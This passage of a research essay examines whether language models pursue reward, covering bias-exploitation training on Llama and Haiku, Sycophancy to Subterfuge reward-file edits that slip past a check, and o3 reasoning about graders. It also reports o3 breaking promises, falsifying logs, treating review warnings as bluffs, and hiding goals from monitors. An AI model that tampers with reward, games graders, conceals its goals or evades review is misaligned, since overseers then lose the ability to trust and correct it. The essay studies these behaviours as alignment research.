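Sheshadri and colleagues made that copy in December 2025 by repeating the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced the second stage with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

To get good examples of exploitation, the researchers told the model that its goal was to maximise its reward-model score, and started its private planning with a sentence to the same effect. They kept only the final answers and added others written without these instructions. Another model scored each answer by how many applicable biases it exploited. For each prompt, the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest, and tried to remove every example where a held-out bias could apply.

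DPO made Llama exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made it exploit the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some answers in which the model ignored a held-out bias that applied. Imitating those answers would teach the model to keep ignoring that bias. In DPO, both answers in a pair may ignore it, so the model learns nothing about that bias from comparing them and keeps the general lesson.

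If this explanation is right, a few counterexamples were enough to keep the goal from covering the held-out biases. Ordinary training might contain many more. For instance, a reward model that actually gives flattering answers higher scores may also have scored thousands of plain answers highly.

Llama also did worse on the news-article test. After training, it favoured a reward model's preference over other people's only slightly more than before, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. By the table above, it might have learned to follow the Oxford study and nothing more general. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found a single feature that was active when the model quoted country populations in brackets, recommended films or encouraged voting, and that also responded to the documents about the biases. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism, but they could share one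 even if the model was following a list.

Because the weights are public, others can compare the stages of training. *When are concealment features learned*, an outside analysis, tracks four features across those stages. Its author had earlier found 43 features that were consistently more active when the model concealed its goal than when it confessed. One of the four tracked features was absent from the original Llama. The analysis helps explain the concealment, which the researchers added separately, more than it explains the goal.

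### A goal or a character from the documents

Some readers took the Haiku result as a counterexample to *Reward is not the optimization target*. One commenter on Anthropic's announcement argued that the model had made reward its target without being instructed to maximise it. Another replied that Turner's essay doesn't apply to Claude, because Claude had first learned to imitate human writing, which is full of people planning to get what they want.

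The first commenter's description makes the experiment seem more convincing than it is. The sample answers used to train Haiku came from a model given special instructions, and in the Llama version those instructions explicitly stated the goal. Training a model on such answers can teach it to behave as if it still had the instructions. The documents also described language models exploiting the biases, as one of Anthropic's researchers confirmed. The second stage could have taught Haiku that it was one of those models, and it would then have behaved as the rest of the description said.

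A model that always plays a character who wants high scores will behave much like a model that wants them, at least in its usual role. The difference matters when explaining what caused the behaviour. If Haiku needed the description, the experiment shows that a reward model's approval can serve as a general goal in a language model, but not that ordinary training would produce such a goal. Real reward models have consistent, undesirable preferences, and *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a way to find them using only a reward model's inputs and outputs. A model in ordinary training would have to discover such preferences from its rewards or happen to read about them, and it would also have to start caring about the reward model itself.

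Højmark and colleagues designed their 2026 test to avoid the problem with the earlier documents. Their own documents describe what graders and other authorities prefer, but the researchers checked that none of them show AI models acting on those preferences, so a model that follows the grader can't simply be copying a character.

They also ran into a different problem in an early version, where the documents gave only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions. Haiku could have made a similar inference, treating a reward model's preferences as evidence of what people want, although Anthropic presented the biases as errors.

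To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues train one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If each copy writes what its documents say the grader prefers, it can't be doing so to please users. They tested this method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

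They then tested versions of the same model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Swapping the preferences changed how often the model used the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the versions trained to cheat. Cheating on tests is unrelated to loops or quotation marks, so this resembles how Haiku extended its behavior to the held-out biases, but here the training included no documents that show AI models seeking reward. These versions were still deliberately trained to cheat, but the researchers found a similar sensitivity to graders in OpenAI's o3, whose reinforcement learning was not meant to teach cheating.

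### The reward model's judgment and the stored number

None of these experiments shows which part of the scoring process a model cares about. A reward model has no opinion apart from the score it produces, so Cotra's distinction between a rater's opinion and the rater's entry doesn't apply to Haiku. The recorded reward can still differ from that score. But every bias on Anthropic's list is about what reward models score highly, so a model that wanted their approval would give the same answers as one that wanted a high recorded reward.

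In the Llama version, the training scores came from the model that counted biases, not from the kind of reward model the documents described. Llama might have learned to raise that count, but the documents had taught it about reward models, and in its confessions before the last stage of training it attributed its behaviour to reward models' biases. A model's idea of what is scoring it can evidently come from what it has read, even when something else produces the scores.

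A small change to the documents could show whether a model pursues the reward model's approval or a high stored reward. They could also describe a software fault that records the maximum reward for any answer containing the word "lighthouse", although the reward model gives such answers a low score. A model pursuing approval would avoid the word, while one pursuing a high stored reward would use it. The researchers would have to keep this case out of training, as they did with the five biases, because rewarding either response would teach the model which one to give.

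## Language models that reason about their graders

Anthropic taught Haiku what reward models score highly and then trained it to act on that knowledge. Other researchers have looked for reward-seeking that nobody intended to create, and have seen models edit a reward file, search for grading scripts and speculate about hidden tests. These actions concern different parts of the scoring process, so in each case we need to ask which part the model was trying to affect.

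### A file that looked like the reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks with flaws in their scoring. In the first tasks, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist to make its work look finished. In a new task, the researchers then told it that a reward model was scoring it in training, gave it access to a folder of code, and asked how many training episodes it had completed. One program in the folder appeared to compute the reward but always returned −10. Another checked that nobody had changed the first.

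The model edited the reward program about 44 times in about 33,000 trials, and seven of those edits got past the check. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it, but developers may never train a model on a series of tasks like this one.

A critic who read most of these transcripts objected that the program couldn't have been the model's real reward function, because it used no reward model and gave every transcript the same score. The critic also found that some edits had little to do with seeking reward. In one trial, the model changed −10 to −9 so that the user would see progress. In another, it thought the constant −10 was a bug and tried to fix it. A second reader rated seven of the transcripts and found three at least partly malicious, three partly benign and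 one neither. One of the paper's authors accepted that the set-up was unrealistic but replied that the edits were objectionable whatever the motive, because the user had asked only for a number.

In a few transcripts the model wrote that it wanted as much reward as possible and then edited the program. If it believed that the program set its reward, it was trying to change the code that produces the stored number, not to influence the grader's judgment, so a language model can form such a plan, at least after this unusual training. We can infer less from the low rate of edits than it may seem, because a model that recognised the program as a fake would have no reason to edit it, however much it wanted reward.

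### Reasoning about graders during training

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives researchers some evidence of what a model is aiming at. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that models sometimes planned in their chains of thought to pass coding tests without solving the problem. A separate monitor looked for signs of self-awareness, such as mentions of reward functions or gradient descent, and flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole training run, most of them false alarms. Turner commented at the time that the models wanted to pass the tests but never wrote that they wanted to pass them to raise a reward.

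Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research described something closer to that in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). They studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities, before any safety training. During this period, the share of samples from alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

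OpenAI examined the same training run further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). Metagaming here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge their character lacks. It became more common in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. The model also reasoned about reward and searched for a grader more often. In one of the alignment tests, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase there wasn't just a result of longer reasoning.

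The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In one transcript, it planned to maximise its final reward and then wrote that it cared only about its grade for the conversation. In another, it considered whether a language model would judge how believable its answer was or a program would check for certain keywords. Schoen has since written that the grader in such reasoning can't be an actual person who claps or frowns, and that models in coding tasks look for a literal grader.

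The monitor in the earlier OpenAI study may have found so little because it looked for mentions of reward functions or gradient descent, and a model can metagame without mentioning either, for example by wondering about hidden tests. The two studies also covered different training runs. If the difference in monitors is the main reason, the results are compatible, and these models think a lot about what will judge their work but much less about how that judgment changes their weights.

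We also can't be sure that a model's remarks about a grader explain its actions. Researchers have suggested that a model may learn to use "the grader wants this" as a convenient excuse because the phrase can justify almost any action. Models sometimes conclude that a grader rewards breaking a rule even after correctly working out how the grader will score the task. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, the model reasoned more and more about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

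Later safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. Between the end of this run and the released o3, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test where the model could falsify logs. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model stopped reasoning this way in the second test or stopped writing the reasoning down.

### Odd and even numbers

The alignment tests use long stories about safety boards and company records, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test. The researchers ask the model for an even number, but a stray field in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn a reward. They count how often the model gives an odd number.

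The researchers gave the test to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from early and late in training, and to the released o3. The late checkpoint followed the hint most often. It sometimes did so even when told that this would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. When told about the review, it often decided that the warning was a bluff. It also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in a programming language known for being very hard to reason in.

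The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model followed it only because such a conspicuous field seemed to be there for a reason. Late in training, the model also followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not when the field described a cost or a loss, so it was responding to what the word meant. This is consistent with a model that seeks a grader's approval, a high stored reward or reinforcement, since a model with any of these aims would expect to achieve it by writing an odd number. The test separates the user's instruction from the scoring process, but it doesn't separate the parts of the scoring process from each other.

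The researchers and their readers also disagreed about why the model wanted reward. Readers commonly thought it cared only about reward in the current episode, which would make it less worrying than a model seeking reward to protect a long-term goal. One of the researchers replied that "we can't tell what it is". A test like Mallen's, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its reward, might normally settle this, but any mention of reward led this model to speculate at length about what its testers wanted it to think.

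A commenter argued that the hint already works as an honest test, because a schemer would leave such obvious bait alone. Taking it would show the developers a problem they know how to train away. The researcher answered that a schemer risks very little by taking the bait. The model had not yet been trained to seem well behaved, and developers don't respond to such minor misbehaviour with retraining thorough enough to change a hidden goal. A schemer might also have learned to pursue reward by habit, without thinking each time about what the reward was for. The commenter still thought taking the bait was a really bad idea for a coherent schemer. Neither had evidence about this model's further goals, though the researcher doubted that it had a coherent long-term plan, because it couldn't yet do long tasks.

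The two motives could lead to different targets. A model that seeks reward to protect another goal cares about how training changes its weights, so it has a reason to prefer the stored reward value used in the update over the grader's approval, while a model that values approval for its own sake does not.

### Newer evidence from o3 and Claude

Højmark and colleagues' paired documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on what models write about graders. In one test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish its coding task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

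| Checkpoint of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed its behavior little. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

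The researchers also compared four o3 checkpoints on 14 coding tests involving style preferences. Later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while the model's choices among those three changed much less. If later checkpoints had only absorbed documents better, we would expect the differences among those three to grow too. This is good evidence that o3's training made it more responsive to graders, although most of the tasks were short.

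This experiment comes close to identifying the model's target, because it lets the model choose which of two parties to please. But as with Haiku, a model whose only target was the stored number would have made the same choices, because nothing in the documents suggests that this number could differ from the grader's verdict.

Models from other developers also show signs of aiming for a grader's approval. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic studied a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released. The researchers took activations from 50 random tokens in each coding transcript and used a second network to translate them into short descriptions. Many of the descriptions mentioned grading, although the model itself almost never mentioned it. Most of these only noted that a grader existed, but some concerned how an action would look to the grader.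 Both kinds became more common during training in environments where Anthropic thought a model-based grader would be easiest to exploit.

Such translations can be wrong, so the researchers also suppressed the network activity that distinguishes writing code for a grader from simply writing code. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less reward in those environments, though the content of its solutions didn't seem to change much.

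All three habits are ways to impress someone who reads the work. They can raise the stored reward only by improving the judge's opinion of the work, so the part of the network that Anthropic suppressed seems to relate to the judge. Anthropic found little awareness of graders in transcripts from the model's everyday internal use, and doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment.

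*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a direction in a model's activations that separates automated graders from human ones. Steering towards the human end favoured words like "thoughtful" and "warmly", while steering towards the automated end favoured code and computing terms. A model may therefore have several ideas of a grader, not counting the stored reward number.

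### Turner's distinction between reward hacking and wanting reward

The term "reward hacking" has covered two behaviours since 2016, and Turner argued in a 2025 essay that many people conflate them when they take widespread reward hacking as proof that models want reward. The first is finding an unintended way to do the task, as when a coding model writes the tests' expected answers into its program. The second is seeking reward for its own sake. A model that did this might overwrite its reward function to return the highest possible number, or search for whatever input its reward model scores highest. Turner thinks almost all reward hacking observed so far is of the first kind.

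The second of those examples leaves the scoring process intact, so we can't always recognise a desire for reward from the action alone. The model's written statements may not help either. Turner notes that a model mentioning a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the text it was trained on. It may also want reward as a means to something else.

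He cites the results of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as support for his view, saying that Claude modified the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That figure seems to leave out most of the edits that the check caught. More importantly, if the program was an obvious fake, we should expect a model to leave it alone whether or not it wants reward.

Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model could end up pursuing reward, partly because models are trained on so much text in which clever AIs pursue reward. But he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a model by itself. His prediction fails if a model chooses reward over completing the task in more than 70% of cases, across varied tasks, and also tries to influence the reward signal. The model must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. Deceiving whoever assigns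 the reward would count as influencing the signal, so even this result wouldn't show whether the model was pursuing the grader's approval or the stored number.

One commenter on the essay thought that o3 really wants to "solve the task", but in a sense that can include tampering with the tests, which is closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. The commenter doubted that o3 would interfere with the reward circuit itself if it could, but thought that a stronger version of this motive could still make reinforcement learning unsafe.

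Another commenter thought that nobody really expects an AI to care about the literal reward, just as nobody expects evolution to make people want to spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. This commenter often says that training makes an AI want reward, but means that the AI does what an untampered reward function would score highly. This is close to Kokotajlo's description of an agent that does what training would have reinforced. Others defend the literal version, and one called it pretty plausible because many people would try stimulating their own brain's reward system if they could do it reliably.

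The distinction may affect what developers should do, even if almost nobody predicts a desire for the stored number. One commenter asked what developers should do differently, given that a deployed model may have no reward to overwrite. The reply was that they would need to put much more effort into protecting the reward function, and that models that keep learning in deployment may still receive rewards there.

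The distinction is also unclear in some cases. One commenter described an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and altered the timer to return zero. Someone suggested locating each intervention on the causal chain, and placed the timer among the inputs to the reward function, like a camera. Similarly, a model that edits test files used by its grader changes how its reward is computed, which is reward tampering, but its goal may only have been to make the tests pass.

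### Separating the grader from the stored value

To find out which target a model pursues, researchers could give it a task in which each action satisfies at most one target. Suppose the task is again to write the median function, and the model has three pieces of information. First, one of the tests is wrong, so the grader rejects correct code. Second, a software fault records a reward of 0 on this task regardless of the grader's verdict. Third, the model can change either of two files, one holding the value that the update reads and the other holding the log.

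| What the model does | Correct code? | Grader's verdict | Value the update reads | Value in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes correct code | Yes | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | No | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Submits nothing and changes the update's file | No | Fail | 1 | 0 |
| Submits nothing and changes the log | No | Fail | 0 | 1 |

A model that cares about correct code should choose the first row, one that wants the grader's approval the second, and one that wants reinforcement the third. The last row would attract a model that wants a high number on record even if the number has no effect. All four actions should take about the same effort, and the developers should tell the model that it may take any of them. Otherwise it might leave the files alone only because it expects punishment.

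A model might also edit a file out of curiosity, or because it thinks the researchers want it to. The critic of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* compared that experiment to a bare room with a hole in the floor and a sign telling visitors not to go in. Many visitors would step in because they took it for the point of the exercise. Researchers could test for this with the method used by Højmark and colleagues, training one copy of the model on documents in which the update reads file X and file Y is a log, and another on documents with the roles reversed. Suppose the first copy changes X in 70% of attempts and the second in 10%. The difference of 60 points would show that the file's role affects the model's choice. If both copies changed X in 40% of attempts, the edits must have some other cause.

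The test also needs a useless action for comparison, as experiments with small networks show. Metoyer classified all 80 agents that could reset their own needs as tamperers. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), adding a free reset action cut the number of agents that solved their task from all 20 to 4. These agents typically used the reset more than 45 times per episode, but this is weak evidence of a preference, according to the paper, because an agent that keeps failing has time to try every action many times. If a language model changed the update's file no more often than it changed a file with no function, we couldn't conclude that it wanted reward.

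A follow-up experiment could help resolve the dispute over the odd and even numbers. The researchers would tell the model, truthfully, either that they will keep the copy with the new weights or that they will delete it straight after the update. A model that pursues a high number for its own sake should change the file in both cases, but one protecting a long-term goal has much less reason to change it if the copy will be deleted.

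The hardest problem is that the model may not believe any of this. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and then side with the user because they expect graders to reward that. A model that seeks approval could therefore write correct code to impress whoever reads the results. Training the model on documents that state the facts makes this less likely, but models don't always recall such facts when they work on a task.

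No experiment so far has let a language model choose between pleasing a grader and changing a file. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested only the second option, and Højmark and colleagues tested only the first. The most informative experiment would offer both options at several checkpoints from two training runs, one with ordinary scoring and one with occasional recording faults that the model could learn to predict. The correlation argument implies that the model's choices should shift during training from correct code to the grader's approval, and then to the value used in the update. If an agent moves to a signal only when doing so earns more reward, the last shift should appear only in the run with predictable faults.
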